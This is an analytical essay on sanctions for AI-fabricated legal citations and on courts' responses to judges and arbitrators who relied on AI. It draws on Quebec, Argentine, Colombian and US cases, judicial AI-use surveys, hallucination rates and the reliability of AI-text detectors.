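People representing themselves account for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587, with a few involving experts, judges and others. Rule 11 covers both groups, but the threat of a sanction affects them differently, because someone without a lawyer has no licence to lose, may have little money and may not know how to look up a case.

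The American decisions involving lawyers numbered 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Not all of these lawyers were punished, since the database includes warnings and orders to explain. Vaquill found a recorded payment of more than $1 in only 158 of the 587 cases, about one in four, and a professional sanction in 116. The median payment was $3,000, including fee awards.

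### Why a rising count does not prove that sanctions fail

Rodriguez infers from the growing number of cases that current sanctions do not deter lawyers. But the number of recorded cases is the product of how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, what share of those filings contain an unchecked fake citation, and what share of those fakes end up in a recorded decision. Deterrence should lower the share of filings with unchecked fakes, but the total can still rise, as the table shows with invented figures.

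| | AI-assisted filings | Share with an unchecked fake | Share of fakes recorded | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100,000 | 0.2% | 20% | 40 |
| Second year, same detection | 300,000 | 0.1% | 20% | 60 |
| Second year, better detection | 300,000 | 0.1% | 40% | 120 |

In the second row, lawyers are twice as careful, but cases still rise by half because AI-assisted filings triple. In the third row, courts also detect twice the share of fake citations, so cases triple.

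AI-assisted filings have become more common. Rodriguez cites a 2025 survey in which 54 percent of lawyers at private US firms used generative AI at work. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million federal civil filings and found that the share of plaintiffs representing themselves rose from 11.3 to 16.9 percent after AI tools became widespread. In the types of case where that share rose most sharply, about 14 percent of self-represented plaintiffs' complaints, excluding those on standard forms, had a writing style that suggested AI use. Those complaints also contained more citations than the others, and so more opportunities for a fake one.

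Detection of fake citations has also changed. A Minnesota court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's fictional citations, and said that courts "should not be left as the last line of defense". ABA Journal reports that judges are using stronger language towards lawyers who overlook their opponents' fakes. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker and invites readers to send him cases he has missed. His database is likely to become more complete as it becomes better known.

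Still, the figures make it hard to believe that the publicity over *Mata* had already made lawyers much more careful. Decisions involving lawyers rose almost fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025. For the careless share to have halved over that period, the number of AI-assisted filings multiplied by the recorded share of fakes would have had to grow about thirtyfold. If lawyers filed five times as many AI-assisted documents, the recorded share would still have had to grow sixfold, which isn't impossible for a new database.

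The growth has slowed since. If the pace up to October continued, there would be about 465 decisions involving lawyers in 2026, or 2.25 times the 2025 total. More AI use and better detection could explain that increase even if lawyers are checking more. But slower growth doesn't prove that sanctions work either. Newer AI systems produce fewer fabrications, as the Ninth Circuit noted in *LNU*, so the number of cases could fall even if lawyers check citations no more than before.

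### How to measure the deterrent effect

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much sanctions reduce unchecked citations. An analysis on Social Science Space confirms the "explosion" of incidents in 2025 but does not separate the deterrent effect of sanctions from the growth in AI use. Legalytics reviewed 100 recent resolved cases from Charlotin's database to see what courts did once lawyers knew of the errors, but did not examine whether sanctions prevent them.

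The legal-writing expert Bryan Garner argues that personal penalties change behaviour. A lawyer who has paid one, Garner writes, "is unlikely to treat citation-checking as a dispensable step again". That is plausible, but penalties are meant mainly to influence lawyers who have only read about them. A warning alone can fail even with the person warned. *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*, a guide from the New York State Bar Association, describes a case in which more than half of the fabricated citations came after the offender knew about the problem.

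To measure deterrence, researchers would need a random sample of all filings, including those that nobody challenged. Software could look up every citation and flag the ones that match no real case, so the count would not depend on alert opponents or Charlotin's readers. Researchers could then compare the change in the rate of fakes after a prominent local sanction, such as *Withers*, with the trend in similar districts where no judge had imposed one. Because courts disagree over bad faith, researchers could also compare the Second Circuit with circuits that punish honest carelessness.

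If one filing in 1,000 contained a fake citation, researchers would need about 47,000 filings in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that sanctions had halved the rate. Computers could check that many if the researchers had access to the filings and to a complete collection of case law.

Invented cases might become rarer because lawyers are reading their cases, running a citation checker or avoiding AI. To tell these causes apart, the researchers would need to estimate which filings involved AI, perhaps from writing style as Cohen-Sasson did. They would also need to have lawyers read a smaller sample of filings to find real cases that the briefs misdescribed. If invented cases became rarer but misdescribed ones did not, sanctions would have led lawyers to confirm that a case exists without reading it.

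### Stronger penalties or milder ones

Rodriguez, who teaches legal writing at Brooklyn Law School, wants to make punishment under Rule 11 more certain, more severe and faster. He proposes to:

- explain in official guidance that a reasonable inquiry means confirming that each authority exists and supports the argument;
- apply the objective test in every case, so that honest carelessness is no defence when the court acts on its own;
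- abolish the 21-day safe harbour for nonexistent authorities;
- let courts award legal fees to the opponent even when the court itself raised the problem.

The last proposal would probably improve detection the most. Under Rule 11, an opponent who finds a fake citation must currently make a separate motion and wait out the safe harbour before recovering any fees. Paying opponents for exposing fakes would give them the stronger reason to look that Shavell's "monitoring from below" requires. *Withers*, where both sides filed fake citations, suggests that courts can't count on opponents to look without that incentive.

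Abolishing the safe harbour involves a trade-off. Under the present rule, a careless lawyer who is warned about a fake case can replace it and pay nothing. This corrects the error but gives her little reason to check next time. Without the safe harbour she would remain liable, though Rodriguez would let the judge take a prompt correction into account. The change might have little effect, since courts start most of these proceedings themselves.

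Artigliere, a retired Florida judge, and Hamilton, a law professor, would prefer that opposing lawyers call or email about an isolated error, which they argue often fixes it faster and more cheaply than a motion. They consider the sanctions in *Johnson* excessive because the motions were routine, the fake citations did not misstate the underlying law, and two of the three lawyers did not know that anyone had used AI. Other judges had been more lenient. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, two firms whose lawyers had resubmitted a brief with most of its fakes still in it paid about $31,000 in fees and costs, but no individual lawyer was penalised.

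They propose that judges rate each case on harm, each lawyer's culpability, how candidly and quickly the lawyers corrected the errors, and the need for deterrence. Low ratings would lead to a correction, a fee award or compulsory training, and high ones to removal from the case or suspension. They also point out that reported cases are a tiny fraction of the millions of documents filed each year. Butler Snow's own review supports this point, since it covered 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabrications.

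The weakness of their scale is that the harm in a case that reaches a judge is often small because somebody caught the fake citation. Under the standard formula, the penalty should equal the harm divided by the chance of detection. Rodriguez lists eight fee awards with stated amounts, and their median is about $5,700. If that is a fair measure of the harm and courts catch one fake in five, the penalty should be about $28,500, well above the usual fine.

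But a lawyer's losses include more than the fine. Having to show every client an order like Manasco's could easily cost a partner more than $28,500. So Artigliere and Hamilton may be right that *Johnson* went too far, even though Rodriguez is right that a $2,000 fine is usually too little.

### Duties for firms

In each of *Johnson*, *LNU* and *Withers*, a lawyer signed a document on the assumption that a colleague had checked it. This is free riding within a legal team, and larger fines for the signer may not prevent it if she trusts her colleagues. A firm can assign the checking to a particular person and confirm that they did it.

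Rule 11 already makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. Butler Snow avoided sanctions because Judge Manasco had to use her inherent power, which required bad faith, and she found that the firm had acted reasonably by setting up policies and training. That reasoning protects firms that make an honest effort, but it also lets a firm protect itself by writing a policy that nobody follows. The firm in *LNU* said it prohibited AI and told its writers to check their citations, but its lawyers admitted they did not normally check the writers' work.

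Artigliere and Hamilton recommend a log of who added each citation, who verified it and how, plus an independent check before filing and periodic audits. Such a log would give a court better evidence than a policy would, although people can fill in a log without reading the cases. If a firm had to pay for every fake citation, it would have a reason to check whether its log was accurate.

Courts have also tried to make firms teach one another. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania ordered a lawyer to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group as a "lesson". The judge ordered another lawyer to pay $4,000 to a legal-aid provider.

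### Automatic citation checks

Courts could make checking citations cheaper instead of raising the penalties for not checking. Suppose a lawyer needs two hours to read the cases cited in a brief, at a cost of $300 an hour. If one AI-assisted brief in ten contains a fake and courts catch one fake in five, a $3,000 penalty costs her an average of $60 per unchecked brief, far less than the $600 she saves by not reading. The penalty would have to exceed $30,000 before reading the cases saved her money. But if software could look up every citation in the brief for $20, the $3,000 penalty would be enough to make her use it.

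Artigliere and Hamilton mention such software from Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal research services. It checks the citations in a document, but people without lawyers often can't afford it. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), which tests methods of detecting legal hallucinations, therefore calls for free public access to all case law and for verification tools that non-lawyers can use. It warns that if courts do nothing but raise sanctions, people who represent themselves may stop using AI altogether.

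A court could run the same check on every filing as it arrives and reject citations that match no real case. The chance of detecting an invented case would then be close to 100 percent, which raising fines cannot achieve. Some courts rely on the filer instead. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one set of court rules that requires filings to include a verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". If the charge of false certification against the California lawyer is true, the case shows that such a promise can be unreliable.

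Software that only checks whether cited cases exist would miss real cases that do not support the argument, an error that the Ninth Circuit considers more dangerous in the long run. The court cited 2024 tests in which AI research tools sold to lawyers gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17 to 33 percent of questions. Those tools have probably improved since, but someone still has to read the case closely to catch such an error. Automatic checks would also remove the invented cases that now show that a lawyer has not read the brief, so careless lawyers would be harder to identify.

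## Awards and judgments set aside over the decision-maker's use of AI

When a judge or arbitrator has relied on AI, the main remedy is to set the decision aside. Judges and arbitrators usually can't be fined for this, whereas a judge can punish a lawyer who files an invented citation. Few cases have become public, and the courts that heard them disagree about whether the use of AI is enough reason to annul a decision.

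### A Quebec award built on invented authorities

A Quebec medical clinic claimed CAD 1,225,000 from a public health authority for services it provided between 2019 and 2022. The authority replied that the clinic had missed a 90-day deadline for submitting disputes. After a half-day hearing, the sole arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, agreed with the authority and dismissed the claim in an award of August 2025.

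The claimants went to court in November, pointing to signs that AI had written the award. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, none of the award's legal sources existed. They included three court decisions, an earlier arbitral award and an article attributed to a real professor.

The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award in April 2026 because the arbitral procedure had not been respected. It could not have annulled the award for a legal error. Justice Sheehan reasoned that arbitrators must decide for themselves and keep their deliberations secret, so they may not hand the drafting to a third party, including an AI tool. He found on the balance of probabilities that Jeanniot had delegated his authority, and did not require expert evidence. Mayer Brown describes this as the first publicly reported annulment of an award over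 AI-generated reasoning.

Jeanniot gave a different account to the trade publication Global Arbitration Review. He said he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. If so, he decided the case but was careless about the support for his decision, which is a lesser fault than letting software decide. But the award contained no genuine authority that would have helped a court tell whether he or the software had decided the case.

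The court told the parties to appoint a new arbitrator within 60 days. The health authority lost its award through no fault of its own, and the new arbitrator may still find that the clinic's claim came too late.

### A suspicion put to ChatGPT

The challenger in *LaPaglia v. Valve* had weaker evidence than the one in the Quebec case, where anyone could look up the award's sources. LaPaglia had lost an arbitration against the video-game company Valve, in which the arbitrator had to assess how much competition Valve faced. He asked a federal court in California to vacate the 27-page award. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes his petition in *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed*.

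The petition complained that the award relied on facts nobody had put in evidence, such as the success of horror content on the gaming platform Roblox. LaPaglia's lawyers objected that Roblox is a children's game with no horror elements. A law clerk on their team then asked ChatGPT whether a human or an AI system had written the award's paragraph about Roblox. ChatGPT answered that its awkward phrasing, redundancy, incoherence and overgeneralisation suggested AI.

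Hurried human writing has the same faults. A fairer test would have mixed in paragraphs that the same arbitrator wrote before chatbots existed, to see how many of those ChatGPT also attributed to AI. The complaint about outside facts was stronger, because the parties had no chance to answer those facts, whether the arbitrator got them from a chatbot, a search engine or his own memory.

Valve replied that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's arbitration lawyer for citations fabricated with AI. It also pointed out that the petition cited an 1853 case for a quotation that does not appear in it. In December 2025 the judge dismissed the petition because the amount in dispute did not exceed the $75,000 threshold for a federal court to hear it. She did not rule on whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether that would have mattered.

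### A leftover phrase in an Argentine conviction

In June 2025 Carlos Richeri, a criminal judge in Esquel, in Chubut province, Argentina, sentenced Raúl Payalef to two and a half years in prison for stealing 2,000 pesos and 400 dollars from a flat. Much of the case depended on a police officer's report about security-camera footage and an expert's comparison of the images with Payalef and his car. The defence had argued that both were invalid. A sentence that translates as "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste" appeared just above the part of the ruling that rejected this argument.

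In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel annulled a conviction on its own initiative because of the trial judge's use of AI, and ordered a new trial before a different judge. Neither side had raised the use of AI, and the defence had appealed on other grounds. The three appeal judges noticed a sentence that pointed to it when they read the ruling to answer the appeal.

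The appeal judges could not tell whether Richeri had asked a chatbot to tidy reasoning he had already written or to work out the answer, because he disclosed neither the tool nor the instruction in the ruling. They therefore treated this part of the ruling as having no valid reasons. Two of them also checked the record of his oral verdict for an explanation, but he had given no details.

They also thought he had ignored the province's rules. The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025) allow judges to use generative AI but require human supervision and the protection of personal data. La Nación's *The judge in Esquel who used Chat to draft a sentence* (2025) reports that Richeri had worked on cybercrime as a prosecutor and teaches courses on digital evidence, so ignorance is an unlikely excuse. An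 innocent explanation is still possible, because the word "re-edited" implies an earlier version and Richeri had begun his ruling by promising to write in simple language.

The passage also contained what looks like an ordinary mistake. It described the footage as played at the trial, but one appeal judge noted in a footnote that nobody had played it. The defence had complained about this. A court could have examined that mistake without asking who or what had written the sentence.

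The prosecutors took the case to the provincial high court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, which reversed the annulment in March 2026 (*Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*). It held that a court may annul a ruling only for a substantial breach of constitutional guarantees or a concrete harm to one of the parties. Judges must obey the AI rules, but breaking them does not by itself invalidate a ruling. A reviewing court should examine a judge's reasons, not the tools used to produce them. The high court sent the case to a new appeal panel to decide the defence's original objections, which were still unanswered nine months after the conviction.

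The Quebec and Chubut courts drew opposite conclusions from the secrecy of deliberations. The Quebec court treated it as a reason why an arbitrator may not let an AI tool write his award, while the Chubut court treated it as a reason why nobody may ask a judge what he consulted.

### Rulings that judges withdrew or never issued

One of the Esquel appeal judges had searched for precedents and found the case of Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey. In July 2025 Neals withdrew an opinion in a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix after the company's lawyers told him that it contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of other cases. That month Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, replaced an order that had blocked a state law on diversity programmes in education. The state's lawyers had pointed out that the order named people who were not parties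 to the case and quoted words that were not in the law, mistakes that Wingate at first called clerical.

Senator Charles Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges whether they had used AI and released their replies in October 2025. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

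These two corrections took days, while the Quebec annulment took more than eight months. Nobody had to prove that AI was involved, because a judge can correct his own order while the case is still open. The letters also describe a risk not found in the other cases. Neals and Wingate were overseeing human assistants, who used AI without the judges' knowledge.

In a Colombian case, the Supreme Court intervened before judgment. El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* describes a signed draft conviction that appeared in a court file before the trial evidence was complete. The trial court said somebody had uploaded it by mistake. The Supreme Court reassigned the case to another judge because the draft raised reasonable doubts about the trial court's neutrality, but it left the earlier steps of the trial valid. The draft showed signs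 of AI use, but the same objection would have applied if a clerk had written it.

### What it cost the people responsible

| Decision-maker | What happened to the decision | Known consequence for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec arbitrator | Annulled | Bad publicity |
| Arbitrator in *LaPaglia* | Not vacated | A public accusation |
| Judge in Esquel | Annulled, then the annulment was reversed | Referral for a disciplinary inquiry |
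| Judge in New Jersey | Withdrawn | Questions from a senator |
| Judge in Mississippi | Replaced | Questions from a senator |
| Trial judge in Colombia | Never issued | Removal from the case |

None of these people is known to have paid a fine or served a suspension, although American lawyers have done both for similar carelessness.

Richeri came closest to a formal penalty. The appeal judges referred him to the high court, which supervises the province's judges, and the court opened an ethics investigation, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1257* (2025). It does not appear to have announced a result. Richeri was still sentencing defendants in September 2026, when he ruled in a child abuse case (Guajardo, *Un juez de Chubut aplicó «lenguaje claro» en un fallo por abuso*, 2026). In November the council that handles complaints against judges shelved a misconduct case against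 him, but the accusations listed in Jornada's *El Consejo de la Magistratura archivó la denuncia contra el juez Richeri* (2026) concern matters such as selling courses online and posting on social media, not the AI ruling.

Disciplining a judge has an advantage over annulling the ruling, because it affects the judge and spares the victims of a theft a second trial. Discipline also matters more in Chubut since the high court's decision. If breaking the AI rules does not by itself invalidate a ruling, discipline is the main way left to enforce them. As long as the inquiry has no visible result, other judges in the province may reasonably conclude that even an obvious breach has few consequences.

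The two American judges changed how their chambers work. Neals put his ban on AI in writing. Wingate added a second review of each draft by another clerk and told staff to attach printed copies of the cases the draft cites. These are the only signs in the six cases that a challenge changed how anyone checks, and they come from the judges' own letters.

### Whether the mistake must have changed the result

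Courts often leave a decision standing if a mistake made no difference to it, a principle American lawyers call harmless error. The Chubut high court applied a version of this principle to AI. Another Argentine court, in Morón, did the same when a lawyer left fragments of a chatbot conversation in an appeal, according to Diario Judicial (2026). It held that the consequences depended on the quality of the lawyer's objections and on whether anyone had suffered harm.

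English arbitration law has a similar test. Mayer Brown explain that a party who complains of a serious irregularity must also show "substantial injustice", meaning that the tribunal might well have decided differently without the irregularity. Jeanniot's award might have survived that test, because genuine authorities could have led him to the same result if the clinic really had missed its deadline.

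The main argument for requiring harm before a ruling is set aside is that a party who deserved to win should not have to win the case again. The number of AI-assisted rulings makes this argument more pressing. BarilocheOpina's *Río Negro* (2026) reports that the administrative courts in Río Negro, the province next to Chubut, prepared 3,461 of their 4,373 rulings with AI assistance in the first half of 2026. If AI assistance were a defect in itself, losing parties could challenge nearly four-fifths of those courts' rulings from that period.

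The opposing view is that people have a right to a decision by the person whom the law or their contract appointed, even if software would have reached the same result. French law, for example, allows only a natural person to act as an arbitrator. Supporters can add that if the appointed person never thought about the case, nobody can know what he would have decided, so nobody can tell whether the parties were harmed. LaPaglia's lawyers relied on *Move v. Citigroup*, in which a federal appeals court vacated an award because an impostor had sat on the arbitration panel and nobody could tell whether he had influenced the other arbitrators.

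This argument is persuasive when a judge signs a draft he has not read, but much weaker when he has reached his own conclusion and uses a chatbot to shorten his text. The Quebec court tried to distinguish these cases by weighing how serious the failing was and how it affected the award and the integrity of the process. Under this approach, a reasoned award can survive "minimal or peripheral" use of AI, but not invented authorities at the core of its reasoning.

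A court that reviews only the written reasons rewards text that reads well. Language models can already write decisions that lawyers find coherent, as Posner's experiment showed. A judge in Chubut could sign such a draft unread and have little to fear unless it contained a visible mistake. He would be safer still if he asked for a draft without citations. The Quebec award was set aside because it cited invented sources, whereas the appeal judges in Esquel complained that the missing citations left them nothing to verify.

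A rule against delegating decisions to AI gives judges a stronger reason to read drafts prepared with AI only if a reviewing court can tell whether they did. If the court treats any substantial AI use as delegation, a judge who reads the draft carefully runs the same risk of annulment as one who does not.

### The incentive to hide AI use

A judge who mentions in her ruling that she used a chatbot gives the losing party something to challenge. Suppose that an annulment means 40 hours of extra work for her, and that the chance of annulment is 5 percent if she discloses her AI use and 0.5 percent if she doesn't, because then only a slip would reveal it. Disclosure then adds an average of two hours of work per ruling, while silence adds 12 minutes. Silence would be the worse choice for her only if being caught meant more than 400 hours of extra work, ten times as much as an annulment after disclosure.

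The appeal judges in Esquel wanted judges to disclose their AI use, but their decision may have shown judges how to hide it. One appeal judge admitted that without the chatbot's leftover opening line, "we would never have discovered" that Richeri had used AI. A judge who reads that can protect himself by deleting such a line, which takes less effort than checking the text below it.

The high court's rule removes most of the penalty for disclosing AI use, since that use alone no longer invalidates a ruling. But the rule also gives judges no reason to disclose it, because they don't have to document the tools they use.

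A court could combine the two rules. If a judge recorded which tool she used, for which part of the ruling and how she checked the result, the challenger would have to show that a mistake might have changed the outcome. If she hid substantial AI use, the court would presume improper delegation unless she could show her own work, such as notes or an earlier draft. Recording AI use would then protect a ruling better than hiding it, if the use was discovered. The rule would do little to deter judges who expect their AI use to stay hidden, and the secrecy of deliberations might prevent courts from asking for the notes.

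### Challenges by parties who deserved to lose

Shavell's case for appeals depends on losing parties knowing whether the tribunal decided wrongly, so that those who deserved to lose do not appeal. Challenges based on AI use do not separate these parties from the rest, because a party with a hopeless claim can find a suspicious paragraph as easily as one with a good claim, and has as much to gain from a new hearing.

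Suppose a claimant lost a claim for CAD 1,225,000, the amount in the Quebec case, because it was weak. If she has a 10 percent chance of getting the award annulled and then a 20 percent chance of winning the new hearing, a challenge is worth CAD 24,500 to her on average, so she should file it if it costs CAD 15,000. If she also had to show that the AI use might have changed the result, and this cut her chance of annulment to 2 percent, the challenge would be worth only CAD 4,900 and she would not file it. The chances and costs are made up, but the incentive to challenge grows with the size of the claim, and large claims are common in commercial arbitration.

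To discourage such challenges without requiring proof of harm, courts could insist on evidence that anyone can check, such as a citation to a source that does not exist or a chatbot's phrase left in the text. They would not act on writing style or a chatbot's opinion. This rule would have excluded ChatGPT's opinion in *LaPaglia* but still allowed the Quebec annulment. But it would also protect decision-makers who carefully removed the traces of AI use. Making unsuccessful challengers pay the other side's costs would also help, though it would deter people like Dana Reyes, who cannot afford those costs.

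Mayer Brown note that under English law, a party who takes part in an arbitration without objecting to a defect usually loses the right to complain about it later, unless she could not have discovered it with reasonable diligence. Since looking up a citation takes minutes, this may stop her from challenging an award on the ground that her opponent cited a fake case. The rule cannot apply when the arbitrator introduces the fake case in the award, because the parties first see it when the decision is finished.

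### Cases that nobody discovers

All of these cases became public because something in the text looked wrong to a close reader. A judge who signs a fluent, plausible draft without opening the file leaves no such sign. The known cases are therefore a sample of decision-makers who used AI clumsily, and may be a poor guide to those who decided carelessly. Richeri, for example, may have thought hard about the evidence before he pasted in the wrong line.

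A few scandals reveal little about how often judges sign AI-assisted rulings without reading them, as the Río Negro figures illustrate. Suppose, for illustration, that judges there signed one AI-assisted ruling in ten unread, and that one unread ruling in 1,000 contained a leftover phrase. About 346 unread rulings would have gone out in six months, but the public would see a case like Richeri's only about once every year and a half. The number of visible cases could be the same if judges read every draft and occasionally made a mistake when pasting.

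As with sanctions on lawyers, measuring deterrence would require a random sample of unchallenged work, in this case rulings from Chubut and a neighbouring province. If the Esquel annulment frightened judges into checking, rulings that misstate the trial evidence should have become rarer in Chubut after October 2025. They might have become more common again after the high court reversed the annulment in March 2026.

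## How hidden AI use escapes detection

Judges use AI far more often than the few public cases suggest. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 502 randomly chosen US federal judges, of whom 112 replied. About 60 percent of those who replied had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their judicial work, and 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily. If they are typical of the 1,738 judges from whom the sample was drawn, more than 1,000 have used AI at work. Very few have had to explain it in public, as Neals and Wingate did.

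Most of this use seems harmless. Legal research was the most common purpose, at 30 percent, followed by reviewing documents. Only two of 110 judges said they used AI to draft orders, opinions or other case documents, and two said they used it to make decisions. Two in 110 would be about 32 judges nationwide, but with so few replies the true number could be anywhere from about 4 to 110.

Nearly four in five of the judges did not answer, and those with something to hide may have been the least willing. Only six appeals judges replied. Of the 56 judges who ticked "I don't use AI in my work", 15 had said earlier in the survey that they used one of the listed tools, three of them weekly. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges forgot their use or thought it too slight to mention. They left it out even in a confidential survey that carried no penalty, so a rule that relies on judges to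 report their own AI use would probably miss much of it.

Judges also have to answer for their staff. Two in five judges said that other people in their chambers used AI for legal research, and several did not know whether their staff used it. A third of judges permit or encourage AI use in chambers, 20.4 percent formally prohibit it, 17.6 percent discourage it and 24.1 percent have no official policy. A ban may not stop staff from using AI, since Neals had one when his intern used ChatGPT.

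### Use, error and neglect

Someone who wants to challenge a decision might discover that the overseer used AI, that the decision is wrong, or that nobody checked it. These are separate facts, since a judge can use AI and check every line, or sign a human clerk's mistaken draft without reading it. The table shows what different kinds of evidence reveal.

| Evidence | Shows AI use? | Shows an error? | Shows that nobody checked? |
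|---|---|---|---|
| A citation to a case that does not exist | Very likely | Yes | Yes, for that citation |
| A chatbot's phrase left in a ruling | Yes | No | Only that nobody proofread the passage |
| A flag from an AI-text detector | Probably | No | No |
| A finding that ignores a phone record in the file | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| A log showing a sign-off after 1.2 seconds | No | No | Yes |
| A plausible but wrong weighing of evidence | No | No | No |

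The case in the last row is the hardest to challenge. Suppose the draft in Dana Reyes's case had mentioned her phone record but concluded that she had called about something else, on the grounds that her supervisor's account was more consistent. A referee who had watched both of them testify might have believed Reyes. If the referee signed the draft unread, the ruling would still look like an ordinary judgment about whom to believe, and a court would defer to it. Reyes would know that the finding was false, but losing parties often say that, so her objection would do little to show that the referee hadn't read the draft.

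### Fewer invented citations

Invented citations have exposed most of the known cases of neglect, and the best AI systems now invent very few citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* tested eight generations of ChatGPT on 92 legal drafting tasks, using the version free users got at the time, and looked up more than 8,000 of the case citations it produced. The share that were invented or had the wrong case name fell from about 25 percent in the earliest versions to 1.23 percent in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent with GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

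Later models invent fewer citations, at least to statutes. In tests on Thai law, *NitiBench+* (2026) found that the best of 33 models almost never cited a section that did not exist. When the models had a search tool, all 13 proprietary ones invented none or almost none of the sections they cited, while some small models that rarely searched invented up to 23.8 percent.

The next table shows how much this matters for a document with 20 unchecked citations, assuming every citation is equally likely to be invented. In practice, fakes probably cluster in a few documents, which would lower the figures in the second column.

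| Share of citations invented | Chance of at least one fake among 20 |
|---|---|
| 25% | 99.7% |
| 6.57% | 74% |
| 1.23% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

Invented citations can expose careless overseers, just as deliberately seeded errors do. As these errors disappear, careless overseers will get caught less often without becoming more careful. In the overseer's calculation, the error rate *p* and the detection probability *d* then fall together, so the penalty would have to rise faster than *p* falls to keep her effort the same.

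The errors that remain, such as citations to real cases that do not support the argument, take more work to find. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a federal court's October 2026 review of filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

AI can do some of that work. *Who Checks the Citations?* also planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked AI systems to find them. GPT-5, with access to legal databases, found 83 percent of the misstated holdings and 95 percent of the altered quotations, but only 53 percent of the wrong page references. About six in ten of the passages it flagged were correct. Claude Code, running the newer Opus 4.8, raised far fewer false alarms but found only 63 percent of all the errors. Current models would probably do better.

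A challenger with good software has a reasonable chance of catching a misstatement of law, because the law is public. Mistakes about what a witness said are harder to catch, since only someone who has the file or remembers the hearing can notice them.

### What AI-text detectors can show

LaPaglia's lawyers relied on a poor detector when they offered ChatGPT's opinion that AI had written part of an arbitral award. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked 72 AI models whether people or AI had written various documents. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right about the prose 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best model of late 2026 was right 94 percent of the time.

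Detectors now rarely mistake human writing for AI writing. In a test by Desai and co-authors on about 36,000 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97 percent of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram, a commercial detector, did equally well, though one of the co-authors works for its maker. The documents were mostly essays, news, fiction and academic writing, so the figures may not hold for court rulings.

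Documents that a person wrote and AI polished are harder to classify. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an AI model polish the wording of 642 published abstracts. Two commercial detectors flagged between 38 and 80 percent of the polished versions, depending on the detector and the abstract's age. They flagged none of the originals from 2013 to 2015, but 9 to 15 percent of those from 2023 to 2025.

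Some of those recent authors had probably used AI, so the flags are not necessarily mistakes. But the rate also varied by subject. Pangram flagged 27 percent of recent theology abstracts and 2 percent of chemistry ones. Long words and academic vocabulary were associated with higher scores, which is a reason to be cautious about scores for legal prose.

The rate of false alarms also depends on a detector's settings. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. False alarms were rare, but GPTZero's became about ten times as common when the researchers counted its "mixed" verdicts and accepted less confident ones. Detectors can also disagree. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram and GPTZero gave different verdicts on 118 of 1,000 articles.

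Even when a detector is fairly accurate, most of its flags can be wrong if few people use AI. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 documents, a detector that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the human-written ones would flag 90 AI documents and 45 human ones, so two-thirds of its flags would be right. If AI wrote only 10, the same detector would flag nine of them and about 50 human documents, and only 15 percent of its flags would be right. With the accuracy that Desai and colleagues report for wholly AI-written text, about 99 percent of flags would be right even in the second case.

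None of these figures measures whether overseers checked the AI's work. If overseers had carefully read 80 of the 100 AI-written documents, a perfect detector would still flag all 100, and a court that treated a flag as proof of neglect would be wrong in 80 cases. The detector would also miss every overseer who carelessly approved a draft written by a human assistant.

Detecting AI use becomes less informative as more people use AI. In Río Negro's administrative courts, a perfect detector would flag nearly four-fifths of the rulings, so a losing party would learn almost nothing from the result.

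Desai and colleagues also asked where a text's ideas came from, as distinct from its wording. Several leading models got this right about 90 percent of the time. The appeal judges in Esquel could not determine whether Richeri had asked a chatbot to tidy his reasoning or to supply it. Such a test may not settle that question, because much of the reasoning in a ruling comes from the parties' arguments and earlier cases, whoever drafts it. Even if the test showed that an idea came from a chatbot, a judge who checked that idea against the evidence would have done her job.

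### Asking the decision-maker

The simplest way to find out whether an official read the file is to ask, but the law usually prevents this. The leading American case began in the 1930s, when the Secretary of Agriculture limited what agents could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents complained that he had not considered the evidence himself. In 1936 the Supreme Court agreed that he had a duty to do so, writing that "the one who decides must hear".

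When the dispute returned to a trial court, the agents' lawyers questioned the Secretary at length about how he had studied the record and what he had discussed with his staff. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said he should never have had to answer. It reasoned that nobody may question a judge this way, and that officials who decide cases deserve the same respect. Officials must consider the evidence, but the people affected can rarely find out whether they did.

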